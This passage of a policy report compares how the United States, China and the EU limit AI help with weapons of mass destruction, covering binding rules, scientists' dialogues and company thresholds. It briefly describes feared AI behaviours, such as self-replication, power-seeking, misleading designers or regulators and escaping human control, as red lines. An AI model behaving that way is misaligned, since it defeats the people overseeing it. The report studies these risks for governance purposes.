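China's earlier binding AI rules dealt mainly with content safety, algorithms and data protection, according to Zhao's *China's new AI rules*. The most important one for chatbots, the 2023 Interim Measures for Generative AI Services, forbids content that incites subversion of state power, damages the national image or promotes terrorism, but does not mention weapons. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* calls the general approach "small-incision" legislation, in which regulators write narrow rules for one technology or use at a time. In 2026 these covered AI agents and companion chatbots, among other things. A comprehensive AI law could have included a clause on weapons, but China Briefing's *China's Draft Standard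 on AI Application Security Classification* notes that China removed such a law from its 2025 legislative agenda.

Weapons once came close to being covered by the binding rules. In February 2024 TC260 issued a technical document on generative AI services, which regulators and companies could use in the mandatory safety assessments. AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)* reproduces the document's instruction that providers pay attention to the risk of AI being used to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. Siddiqui and colleagues found that a later draft omitted this instruction.

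The national standard that grew out of the document, the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), took effect in November 2025. It sets exact thresholds for undesirable content in general. A provider may not collect training data from a source if more than 5 percent of a sample is "illegal and unhealthy". At least 90 percent of a sample of the model's answers must be free of all 31 listed kinds of risk. If 20 of 1,000 sampled answers concerned weapons and the model gave dangerous help in all 20, it would still pass with 98 percent as long as every other answer was clean. A pass rate makes sense for offensive remarks, where each failure does a little harm, but a limit on help with weapons has to work almost every time.

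Under the standard, providers should also refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously invite illegal content, and answer all others. Read literally, this would require them to answer a patient would-be poisoner whose questions look like ordinary chemistry. The standard mainly applies to services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, and it defines a service as one offered to the public. A developer who only posts a model's parameters for download may not be providing such a service. The code GB/T marks the standard as recommended, though it gains force because it supports the official filing and registration process. Its translators at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology doubt that the authorities can enforce the stricter measures, given how fast Chinese companies compete.

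Chinese documents for foreign readers are less specific. Most of the thirteen points in the Global AI Governance Action Plan, which China published at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, concern development, infrastructure and access. The point on safety calls for risk assessment, testing and sharing information about threats, but does not single out weapons. That November, a white paper on arms control from the State Council, China's cabinet, described the risks from combining AI with dual-use chemicals as "increasingly prominent". Concordia AI believes it was the first policy document in which the central government itself highlighted that danger. The white paper's nuclear and biological sections do not mention AI. Concordia AI suspects this is simply because China wanted to advertise an AI workshop it had co-hosted with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons,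 since Chinese officials have raised the other dangers elsewhere. Beijing thus connected AI to the chemical weapons treaty about two months after Trump had connected it to the biological one.

Concordia AI's newsletter also gives some evidence of how Chinese institutions rank the danger. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, published a 58-page report on AI safety the same month. It described a method for prioritizing risks by severity, likelihood and technical maturity, and gave loss of control a medium-to-low priority. The report came with CAICT's tests of 15 coding models for cyber misuse but did not discuss CBRN weapons. This surprised Concordia AI, because CAICT's president had spoken publicly about their importance. CAICT observed that foreign evaluations tend to focus on frontier risks, and Chinese ones on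 whether models comply with domestic laws, policies and values.

### The European Union: a general duty with a weapons clause

The EU's AI Act of 2024 is the only one of these documents that binds the developers of powerful models through general law. Its literal red lines are a list of forbidden practices, such as social scoring by governments, and helping someone build a weapon of mass destruction is not on that list. The Act deals with weapons through its rules for general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to do serious harm across the Union. It presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, a tenth of the figure in Biden's order and in the Californian law. A model trained with 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations would fall under the European duties but not the Californian ones.

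The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to test them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The preamble mentions CBRN risks and the lowering of barriers to weapons development. Providers of most open-source models are exempt from some of the Act's requirements, but the exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. The duties apply to anyone who puts a model on the European market, wherever the company is based. They do not cover systems that governments use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so in this respect the Act has the same scope as the proposed red line.

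The details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the Act, or they can show this some other way. Every signatory with a systemic-risk model must assess four risks: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The code does not rank them. It describes the weapons risk as including "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors" and increasing the harm they could do.

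"Significantly" has the same weakness as "meaningfully" in the Seoul ministers' statement, and the code deals with this by leaving the companies to set their own limits. Each signatory defines its own tiers of risk, based on what a model can do, and decides in advance what level it will accept. If a model goes beyond that level, the company should not proceed until it has reduced the risk. Two companies can therefore draw the line at different amounts of help and both comply, as long as the Commission finds their reasoning adequate. The code gives companies a procedure for setting thresholds but does not yet set a common one.

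The duties on general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but for the first year the Commission could not punish a breach. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require a provider to reduce a risk and, if necessary, restrict or withdraw the model. It can fine a provider up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Withdrawal is much less effective once people have copied an open-weight model. A fine may also do little to deter a foreign developer with no staff or revenue in Europe.

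### What a comparison of 44 documents found

Siddiqui and colleagues tried to measure how far American and Chinese thinking overlaps, and their study is the best available evidence on whether weapons stand out from other topics. In April 2024 they collected 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American. They took government texts from a policy database and Concordia AI's survey of Chinese policy, and also included company white papers and the papers that developers publish with new models. They included only national policy, which excluded California's, and most of the texts were from 2023 or later. They left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each country tells its own people.

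Researchers who read both languages then went through each document line by line and tagged passages with the risks and remedies they discussed, using an adapted version of AGORA's categories. This gave 430 passages, 241 Chinese and 189 American. Two authors independently rated the overlap on each topic as strong, moderate or weak, and settled disagreements by discussion.

The only risks with strong overlap were poor reliability and limited transparency towards users. Weapons fell within a broader category of dangerous capabilities, along with cyberattacks, persuasion and self-replication, where overlap was moderate. Within that category, the overlap on CBRN weapons was "quite strong", clearly greater than on persuasion and self-replication, which worried the Americans much more than the Chinese. There was also some common ground on cyberattacks. The study therefore supports a modest version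 of the claim that weapons are the easiest subject to agree on, since overlap on them was greater than on most extreme dangers but less than on ordinary product quality.

Biden's order treated the weapons danger as uplift and weighed it against the help AI gives to defenders, whereas Chinese institutions tended to treat it as forbidden content. CAICT's safety benchmark, one of the closest Chinese equivalents to a weapons test, listed hazardous chemicals as one of more than 20 items, in the same group as gambling and pornography. A content test checks whether an answer contains banned material, while an uplift test checks whether a person can do more after using the model. A model that avoids alarming words but corrects a novice's mistakes could pass a content test and fail an uplift test.

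Agreement was weaker on remedies than on risks. The paper found strong overlap only on using AI to improve safety and on consulting interested parties. Overlap was moderate on model evaluations and external audits, and weak on risk assessments and disclosure of information. This complicates a limit on weapons help, because a duty to assess models and share the results depends on those last four measures.

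The study's method has limits, several of which the paper acknowledges. It includes no formal measure of how consistently different researchers tagged the same passage. Nine documents from the American executive branch supplied 161 of the 189 American passages, and Biden's order dominates these, so its repeal removed much of the American side of the comparison. The study also ends before TC260's first framework, whose concern for non-experts brings it much closer to the American idea of uplift than the Chinese documents the study covered. The overlap on weapons is still at least as large as the study found, because Trump's plan kept the subject and China's later frameworks expanded it. The larger problem is that the study compares wording, not obligations, so it cannot distinguish a warning in a white paper from a rule backed by a fine.

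### Why similar words carry different weight

The table applies the four tests to each power's own requirements, and its last row covers priorities. Each power wrote its documents separately, so there is no common text, and the first row compares their vocabulary instead.

| | United States | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common text | Own wording: chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons | Own wording: nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and missiles | Own wording: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks |
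| Threshold | None in the Action Plan; "expert-level assistance" in California | None for weapons; a 90 percent pass rate for content in general | "Significantly" lower barriers; each company sets its own tiers |
| Duty | Agencies test; large developers must disclose and report in California | Binding on content; weapons measures are advice | Providers of the most capable models must assess and mitigate |
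| Check | CAISI tests in partnership with developers; California can impose penalties | Regulators review public services through filing | Commission can demand documents, test models and impose fines |
| Are weapons ranked first? | No, level with cyberattacks | No, political content drives the binding rules | No, one of four named risks |

The EU has the strongest policy of the three, although its threshold is incomplete. The United States and China both have ways of examining models, but neither national government has set a clear duty tied to the weapons risk. None of the three lets the other two see whether its developers comply. For example, the US and Chinese governments have no right to read the reports that companies send to the European Commission.

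The same phrase can have different consequences in the three systems because its force depends on the institution behind it. An American president's plan directs agencies, but a successor can drop it without a vote in Congress. TC260's frameworks are not binding, but Chinese companies know that its standards may become the questions they must answer before launching a service. In the EU, a voluntary code works because a binding law backs it. A reader who compared only the three weapons passages would conclude that the powers agree closely and might judge the Chinese text the most detailed, even though a developer could ignore the Chinese passage without breaking the law.

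Voluntary rules can also have more force than their formal status suggests. Beijing has many informal ways of making companies follow advice, and an American company may accept CAISI's tests because it wants government contracts. Developers may therefore test for weapons knowledge even where the law doesn't require it.

### Parallel rules or a joint text

Similar rules that each power adopts alone have advantages over a shared declaration. They apply directly to the companies that build the models, work through existing regulators and courts, and don't depend on successful summits or require anyone to reveal secrets to a rival. Under the European rules, an American and a Chinese company that both offer powerful models in Europe have the same legal duty to assess the weapons risk, although neither of their governments agreed to it. This shared duty is closer to a substantive common rule than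 anything Washington and Beijing have written together.

But one side can repeal a parallel rule without breaking a promise to anyone. Biden's reporting duty lasted less than 15 months, and TC260 dropped its instruction about chemical and biological weapons between drafts. In the weakest-link game, where one unguarded model is enough to harm everybody, a country should adopt safeguards only if it thinks the other is more than two thirds likely to keep its own. If it sees a 10 percent chance each year that the other will drop its rule, the chance that the rule survives is 73 percent after three years and 66 percent after four, just below that threshold. If a joint commitment cut the yearly risk to 3 percent, the chance would stay above two thirds for 13 years. The percentages are invented, and governments also leave treaties, but a promise to others usually makes it harder to change course.

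Parallel rules also do not remove differences in where each power draws the line. A model can be unlawful to offer in Europe without further safeguards, acceptable in the United States outside California, and available for anyone to download from China. These gaps leave room for safety arbitrage. China introduced new export controls on AI in October 2026, but Concordia AI judges that they do not mean the end of open-weight release.

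Parallel rules are enough in the own-harm game, which seems to be the EU's position. If governments hold back because they expect others not to act, they need mutual assurance, and a text without checks provides very little of it. A sensible middle course would be to keep the rules separate but agree on what they measure. American and Chinese officials could compare how each tests a model for uplift, which would fit Bessent's wish to exchange best practices on testing. Siddiqui and colleagues recommend something similar, with official talks on evaluating models for capabilities that matter to national security and on keeping them from non-state actors, while standards bodies deal with reliability and other commercial matters. The two governments would first have to settle whether they are testing for forbidden content or for uplift.

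## What scientists and unofficial dialogues have agreed

Experts who do not speak for a government can agree to wording that diplomats would need instructions to accept. In March 2024, scientists from China and the West agreed on a sentence saying that AI systems should not help with weapons of mass destruction. No government has adopted it. The scientists have since shifted their attention to AI systems that deceive their makers, and later to cyberattacks. Their latest statement covers biological weapons but not chemical, nuclear or radiological ones.

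### Five dialogues, from Oxford to London

Most of these joint statements come from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua convened the first dialogue in October 2023. The Safe AI Forum, which organises the series, takes no money from corporate AI laboratories, according to IDAIS.

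The first group met near Oxford and published its statement the day before the Bletchley summit opened. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) lists 19 signatories, four of them from Chinese institutions. They wrote that frontier systems "may soon be capable enough to help terrorists develop weapons of mass destruction" and that future systems might escape human control. They asked governments to define red lines, without proposing any, and to shut down any system that crossed one, along with all its copies. They also wanted governments to register powerful models, including open-source copies and derivatives, and without such a register nobody could find the copies to shut down.

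At the second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, the scientists supplied the missing list. The IDAIS statement has five red lines:

- No AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance.
- No system should take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence.
- No system should "substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction". Nor should any system breach the conventions that ban biological and chemical arms.
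- No system should be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- No system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about how likely or able it is to cross the other four lines.

The weapons line is wider in one way and narrower in another than the limit that politicians find easy to support. The word "actors" includes governments, so read literally the line would forbid an AI system from helping an American or Chinese state laboratory design a warhead, which the politicians' limit would not do. But the line mentions only design. The two conventions also ban producing and acquiring biological and chemical weapons, so the reference to them presumably covers a terrorist who needs help growing a pathogen. No such reference covers someone who already has a design for a radiological device and wants help building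 it. "Substantially increase" describes uplift, but the scientists did not specify how much is substantial or compared with what.

The scientists proposed requiring developers to show convincingly that their systems would not cross the lines, and giving countries access to global markets only if an international audit found that their rules met a common standard. These proposals go well beyond anything governments have signed. Toby Ord, an Oxford researcher who attended, told Silicon UK that he had found "remarkable agreement" (*AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’*, 2024). The scientists then presented the lines to senior Chinese officials and chief executives. The organisers' account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), reports that the officials "expressed enthusiasm".

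The third dialogue, in Venice in September 2024, was about how to enforce the red lines. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) does not mention weapons by name. Its signatories wanted developers to show national authorities that their systems would not cross red lines "such as those" on the Beijing list. They proposed early-warning thresholds, levels of capability at which a model might be getting close to a red line, but set none for weapons. A model below the threshold would need only limited testing. Above it, the developer would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative argument that would convince the scientific community, and governments could require independent experts to approve it before training continued. The signatories also called for research into ways for states to verify each other's claims.

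The fourth dialogue, held in Shanghai in July 2025, dropped the subject of weapons and focused on deception and the possibility of AI systems escaping human control. The scientists called for global, verifiable red lines on how AI systems behave. Neither the organisers' summary nor the account in Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) mentions weapons. The omission matters because methods for keeping AI systems obedient would not necessarily stop one from helping a terrorist who gave it orders. Chinese experts were still concerned about weapons. A few days later, at the World AI Conference in the same city, the head of CAICT, Yu Xiaohui, warned publicly that people could misuse advanced AI for all four kinds of weapon.

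The London dialogue of April 2026 returned to non-state actors. In the statement, which Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) reproduces in full, the scientists asked states to recognise a "common threat" from the spread of cyberattack and biological misuse capabilities. They said the United States and China had a particular responsibility for coordination. They expected people with minimal capacity to gain some state-level cyberattack methods within a year, and biological capabilities to follow more slowly. The statement mentions loss of control only in its closing paragraph.

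They also thought AI models gave more uplift than the early RAND analyses had found. They wrote that in two years frontier systems had gone from performing well below PhD-level experts to outperforming them on open-ended biology questions, laboratory protocols and troubleshooting. Controlled studies had found substantial uplift over the internet alone in writing virology protocols, and by mid-2025 models could help non-experts with some laboratory steps.

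| Dialogue | Main subject | Place of weapons of mass destruction | Duties and checks proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, Oct 2023 | Misuse and loss of control | A warning about terrorists | Registration, outside audits, shutdown |
| Beijing, Mar 2024 | Red lines | One of five lines | Proof from developers; an international audit of national rules |
| Venice, Sep 2024 | Enforcing the lines | Only by reference to Beijing | Safety case above an early-warning threshold |
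| Shanghai, Jul 2025 | Deception and loss of control | None in the organisers' summary | Safety testing; verifiable limits on behaviour |
| London, Apr 2026 | Attacks by non-state actors | Biology only, after cyberattacks | Uplift tests, restricted access, mandatory DNA screening |

The London statement's proposals on biology are the most practical of the series, although it does not contain the term "red line". Only vetted researchers would have access to the most dangerous biological capabilities until defences improved. Leading countries would test whether models give meaningful uplift to experts and to non-experts, with tiers of oversight like those for biological laboratories. Governments would also make DNA screening compulsory. For open-weight models, the scientists recommended removing dangerous biological knowledge from the training data, but conceded that this would only slow the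 spread of that knowledge.

Even so, the scientists asked for more on cyberattacks. They wanted a "legal compact" with agreed thresholds that would trigger testing and delay a release. They did not propose an equivalent for biology. They also did not mention chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons, so they have replaced a broad, vague ban with detailed advice about biological weapons alone.

### Expert talks with other priorities

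Experts closer to foreign policy have focused mostly on military AI. Between 2024 and 2025, Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a Geneva organisation that mediates in conflicts, held four dialogues between Chinese and European experts from think tanks, technology companies, international organisations and universities. According to Tsinghua CISS's *China–Europe Track II Dialogue on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the participants worked through two scenarios. In one, a military decision-support system misidentifies civilian ships. In the other, an army uses AI-enabled weapons on land and nobody is sure who is responsible for the consequences.

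The participants consistently agreed that the risks were urgent and that talks should continue. They also identified common technical risks, such as biased algorithms and people's tendency to trust a machine's recommendations too much. The published summary mentions differences in priorities between the two sides without naming them. It does not mention AI helping anyone obtain weapons of mass destruction, probably because none of the dialogue's stated aims concerned civilian models and not because the two sides disagreed. The experts could not say how governments and private companies should divide responsibility for AI, which matters because a limit on weapons assistance would fall mainly on private companies.

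CISS runs a similar dialogue with Brookings on the American side. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), R. David Edelman, who has taken part in a US-Chinese expert track on AI and national security for seven years, talks to Ryan Hass about its value. Brookings lists shared concern over AI-enabled cyber and biological risks among the subjects they discuss, and the scientists chose the same two risks in London two months earlier. Sun, who also works at CISS, includes biosecurity and terrorist use of AI among the dangers that neither country can handle alone. But the specific task he suggests for unofficial talks is to define which strategic systems besides nuclear weapons should stay under human control. The NTI and CACDA statement mentioned earlier addresses biological risks more directly because it concentrates on biology.

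### The Global Call

In September 2025 campaigners urged governments to take up the scientists' idea. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, led the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* with The Future Society, a non-profit, and CHAI, the Berkeley centre that had helped organise the Oxford dialogue. According to The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness* (2026), the non-profit co-presented the appeal at the UN General Assembly. Bengio and Russell supported the appeal, as did Yi Zeng, who directs a Beijing institute for AI safety and had signed the first three IDAIS statements.

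The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* urged governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026, building on existing frameworks and companies' voluntary commitments, but left them to decide which limits to include. Help with weapons appears only indirectly, as when one supporter warns of "engineered pandemics". Anthony Aguirre, of the Future of Life Institute, told Communications of the ACM that the call represents "a very strong consensus". That may be true of the idea that some red lines should exist.

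There is less agreement on which red lines to draw. After the call, The Future Society brought more than 140 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society to London for its Athens Roundtable. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) lists seven areas for red lines that came out of the discussions. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats are one of them, alongside manipulation and children's safety, loss of control, cyberattacks, control of critical infrastructure, autonomous weapons, and human rights. The organisers state that the specific lines "do not represent full consensus among participants". The IDAIS scientists had agreed on five lines in two days, but they were a smaller group of people already worried about extreme risks.

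### A line or a scale

Liu Chong, of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a Chinese security think tank, objects to setting an abstract red line. In September 2026 he preferred that countries agree on shared levels of risk and on what to do at each level.

Several thresholds might work better than a single red line. Suppose two governments measure how many more steps of a harmless laboratory task a novice completes with a model than with the internet alone. At 10 percent more, the developer would have to monitor suspicious requests. At 30 percent, only verified users would get access, and at 60 percent the developer could not release the model. With only a red line at 60 percent, nobody would have a reason to act on a model at 55 percent, although its successor might cross the line within months. The governments could also adopt the lower levels while still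 arguing about the highest.

A scale also has drawbacks. The two governments would have to negotiate three numbers instead of one, and they would still need a common test, which they lack. They could also adopt the easier levels and postpone the hardest one indefinitely. If the highest level forbids release without exception, it is itself a red line.

Liu's position is therefore not far from that of the scientists he seems to disagree with. They proposed early-warning thresholds in Venice and tiers of oversight in London, and Sun wants the two countries to promote ways of grading risk that many others could accept. The disagreement is mainly about whether to settle the ban or the thresholds first. A one-sentence ban gives leaders a common text and leaves the threshold for later, as at Seoul, while Liu would begin with the thresholds. Starting with thresholds takes longer and would not remove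 the politics. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong similarly argues that verification cannot take the politics out of deciding where a red line goes.

### How much the signatures are worth

The participants chose to attend these meetings, and a scientist who thinks that AI gives terrorists little help, or that talk of catastrophe is a distraction, has little reason to spend three days drafting a statement about it. The four founders signed all five IDAIS statements and many others signed more than one, so the statements are not independent pieces of evidence. Their agreement shows that Chinese and Western scientists who already worry about extreme risks can agree on wording, but not how common their view is in China or the West.

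Some participants are close to their governments. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, signed the Beijing, Venice and Shanghai statements. CISS does research commissioned by China's foreign ministry, among others. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists 32 signatories to the Shanghai statement, nearly half of them based in China and two of them from the industry ministry's CAICT. These ties make the participants less independent but their signatures more informative about Beijing's position, because people in such positions would be unlikely to endorse a ban on AI help with weapons if they thought their government opposed the idea. Their signatures are decent evidence that the subject is acceptable in Beijing, but not that the government would impose any duty on Chinese developers.

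Signing also creates few obligations. The Beijing signatories included Zhang Peng, who runs the Chinese developer Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance. The statement called on developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, which would be a very large expense for either company. But the two men signed as individuals, so neither company took on an obligation.

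A survey could avoid some of these problems, but none seems to have asked Americans, Chinese and Europeans, whether experts or the public, to rank the same list of AI dangers. The consultation before the UN's Geneva dialogue is a poor substitute. Its contributors selected themselves, and Tanner and colleagues report the results by type of contributor, not by country. Contributors also ranked broad priorities such as safety and transparency, so someone who put safety first may have been thinking of deepfakes rather than weapons of mass destruction. A useful survey would draw random samples in all three places and make respondents choose between dangers, since most people will call biological terrorism serious if asked only whether it is.

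### From dialogues to official texts

Unofficial dialogues should be judged by whether officials take up their ideas. Official positions on AI help with weapons of mass destruction resemble the dialogues' ideas in several ways, but there is no proven case of officials borrowing from them.

The Seoul ministers wrote their weapons paragraph ten weeks after the Beijing dialogue. Like the scientists, they cited the biological and chemical weapons conventions and raised the danger of models that copy themselves. But the G7 code of conduct had already linked AI, non-state actors and all four kinds of weapon more than four months before the scientists met. The ministers' wording on non-state actors is also closer to the G7's than to the scientists' red line, which covers all actors. The ministers did not adopt a red line, although Brian Tse asked for one at their session.

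The evidence that the scientists influenced China's framework is weaker than the timing suggests. TC260 published the framework, with its warning about weapons, six months after officials heard the scientists' proposals, but in February 2024, a month before the dialogue, it had already told providers to watch for help with biological or chemical weapons. The framework's wording is also closer to President Biden's order of October 2023, which described models that make it easier for non-experts to design, synthesize, acquire or use such weapons. TC260's warning contains the same four verbs in the same order, whereas the scientists had used only "design". If the Chinese drafters borrowed the passage, they probably took it from the US government.

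One of the scientists' phrases appears in similar form in a Chinese official text, but with a different meaning. In Oxford and Venice, the scientists called AI safety a global public good, meaning that everyone benefits from it and so everyone should pay for it. The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs calls AI itself an "international public good", which is an argument for sharing the technology. The resemblance may be a coincidence, and in any case it doesn't support a limit on AI help with weapons.

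The dialogues may have influenced institutions more than wording. At Venice the scientists wanted governments to fund AI safety institutes properly. Five months later China launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a coalition of leading institutions that presents itself as China's counterpart to other countries' institutes. Concordia AI reports that an official confirmed in July 2025 that the government had supported its creation. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls the association a victory for a group of Chinese policy specialists who have long warned of catastrophic risks, and an example of how ideas about AI safety spread from one political system to another. CnAISDA hosted the conference session at which Yu gave his warning about weapons. But Britain and the United States had set up their own institutes before the Venice meeting, so China already had examples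 to copy. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (ITU, 2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, cites Ya-Qin Zhang's call for continued investment in research to define red lines, but the agency cannot impose one.

The most recent official statements to resemble the scientists' are American. Four weeks after the London dialogue, Bessent spoke of halting the proliferation of powerful models to non-state actors, and in September he named cyber and biological weapons capabilities together, as the scientists had. But the Trump administration had paired cyberattacks with weapons in its AI plan nine months before the London meeting, so the pairing need not have come from the scientists.

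## What developers and their models do in practice

Each company decides how its model answers a question about a pathogen, whatever officials and scientists write. The largest American developers have set thresholds for help with biological weapons and, since 2025, have added safeguards to models that might cross them. The leading Chinese developers and the French company Mistral, the EU's top developer, have published much less. Outsiders who tested these companies' models, mostly in 2025, generally found weaker safeguards.

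### What the companies promised

Companies have signed several pledges on severe AI risks, but few of the texts mention weapons. The broadest is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies accepted in Seoul on 21 May 2024, the day before ministers there agreed on their weapons paragraph. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text. Each company promises to define thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable and to explain how it chose them. "In the extreme", it will not develop or deploy a model whose risks it cannot keep below those thresholds. The text does not name any weapon, but the thresholds should also align with international agreements that the companies' home governments have joined. The United States, China and France all belong to the biological and chemical weapons conventions, so a company that followed this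 clause could hardly leave those weapons out of its thresholds.

Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) was the only Chinese company among the first 16. MLex (2025) reports that two more Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined in February 2025, along with the American companies Nvidia and Magic. The original signatories had promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit that month. A safety framework sets out a company's thresholds and its response if a model crosses one. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, tracks published frameworks in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. By December 2025, nine of the eleven American signatories had published one. The three Chinese signatories and Mistral, the only signatory from the EU, had not.

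In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and DeepSeek, signed AI Safety Commitments announced by CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, finds some of the wording identical to that of the Seoul commitments and thinks Seoul directly inspired it. He thinks the main difference is that only the Seoul text is built on red lines. According to AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024), the Chinese companies promised to set "realistic" risk baselines of their own and to test large models in fields such as education, healthcare and finance, but did not mention weapons.

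Singer suspects that Beijing found red lines too restrictive at a time when it wanted AI to speed up the economy. He also notes that an earlier pledge from the same industry alliance became the basis for binding Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, so this one could still become regulation. Secrss' *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025) gives the text of a revised version of the pledge. CAICT's head, Yu Xiaohui, helped to launch it in Shanghai in July 2025, apparently at the same session where he warned that people could misuse AI for all four kinds of weapon. The new version adds a promise to prevent misuse in "high-risk scenarios", which could equally cover a pathogen or a bank's computer system, and the companies still set no threshold.

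The most specific Chinese text is a risk management framework published in 2025 by the state-funded Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI. Companies do not have to follow it. The framework defines a red line as an unacceptable outcome and a yellow line as a threat scenario that serves as an early warning, which is close to what the IDAIS scientists proposed in Venice. The laboratory has since applied the framework to current models. Its first report, in July 2025, assessed seven areas, including biological and chemical risks. The update, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), assesses five, including cyberattacks, deception and self-replication, but leaves out biology and chemistry.

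The newest American pledge does less on weapons than any of these. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed a White House accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. AP reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. None of these measures defines how much help with a weapon is too much. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

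### Where companies draw the line

The safety frameworks are far more precise than the pledges that led to them. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review that many governments support, the number of companies with a framework more than doubled in 2025, to at least twelve. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve frameworks, nine from American companies and one each from Canada, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Eleven list help with biological weapons, or with a wider group of weapons that includes them, as a danger. Eleven also list cyberattacks or malware, but only six include nuclear and radiological weapons. Most of these companies agree that weapons assistance needs a limit, but they do not treat it as a clearer case than cyberattacks.

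The table sets out how five of the companies define the level of help that triggers stronger safeguards.

| Company | Weapons covered | Who would gain the ability | Baseline for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (2025 version) | All four kinds | People with basic technical training; at a higher level, state programmes with moderate resources | None in the threshold itself |
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical | Novices with basic relevant training; at a higher level, experts developing a new threat | Tools available in 2021 |
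| Google DeepMind | All four kinds | People or groups with low to medium resources | The same scenario without generative AI |
| Meta | Biological and chemical | Small cells with low or moderate skill; skilled groups for more harmful agents | What AI alone would make possible |
| Microsoft | All four kinds | People with a science or engineering education for known threats; experts for new ones | Public information counts as low risk |

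Anthropic's upper threshold goes beyond the limit that politicians find easy to support, because it includes help to governments. The differences in baseline, shown in the last column, matter more, because the tools that people already have now include other companies' models. Suppose a novice completes 10 percent of a harmless laboratory task with the tools of 2021, 30 percent with an open-weight model available today, and 32 percent with a company's new model. The new model adds 22 percentage points to the 2021 result but only 2 to today's, so the company could release it without safeguards on the ground that it makes almost no difference. The next company could make the same argument about a slightly better model. OpenAI and Google DeepMind avoid this by fixing the baseline at a point before such models existed or by excluding them. Governments that wanted a common threshold would have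 to do the same, or the least careful developer would in effect set the limit for everyone.

American developers have already acted on these thresholds, as they report in system cards, the documents that describe a new model's tests and safeguards. OpenAI rated the biological risk of its o1 models as medium in 2024, and in early 2025 it described a later system, deep research, as "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help. In July 2025 it began treating ChatGPT agent as having reached the "High" threshold in the table, and in August it did the same for its GPT-5 reasoning model. Anthropic had taken a similar step in May with Claude Opus 4. Both companies said they could not rule out that a model had reached the relevant threshold, though neither claimed proof, so they added safeguards such as classifiers, separate programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous biology. The summary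 in AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* lists stronger safeguards against biological misuse among the year's main developments.

Acting on doubt is the right approach for a limit that nobody should ever cross, although some legitimate biologists will be refused help. However, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card on nine developers, finds that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all diluted or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally as a model approaches a red line, and that some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. This is a reasonable response to doubt about the other players in the weakest-link game, but it means that a company could go on selling a model it considers dangerous because a rival sells one too. The index's reviewers also want OpenAI to stop letting its leaders overrule its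 internal safety advisory group.

The American government can also intervene. According to the same index, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic's Fable 5 suspended within days of its public release in June 2026, using an export-control directive and citing national security. Similar restrictions later applied to an OpenAI model. The index describes the order after discussing how well an earlier Anthropic model could break into software, so the main concern may well have been cyberattacks. But the government could use the same power against a model that gave too much help with a pathogen, even though no American law defines how much help is too much.

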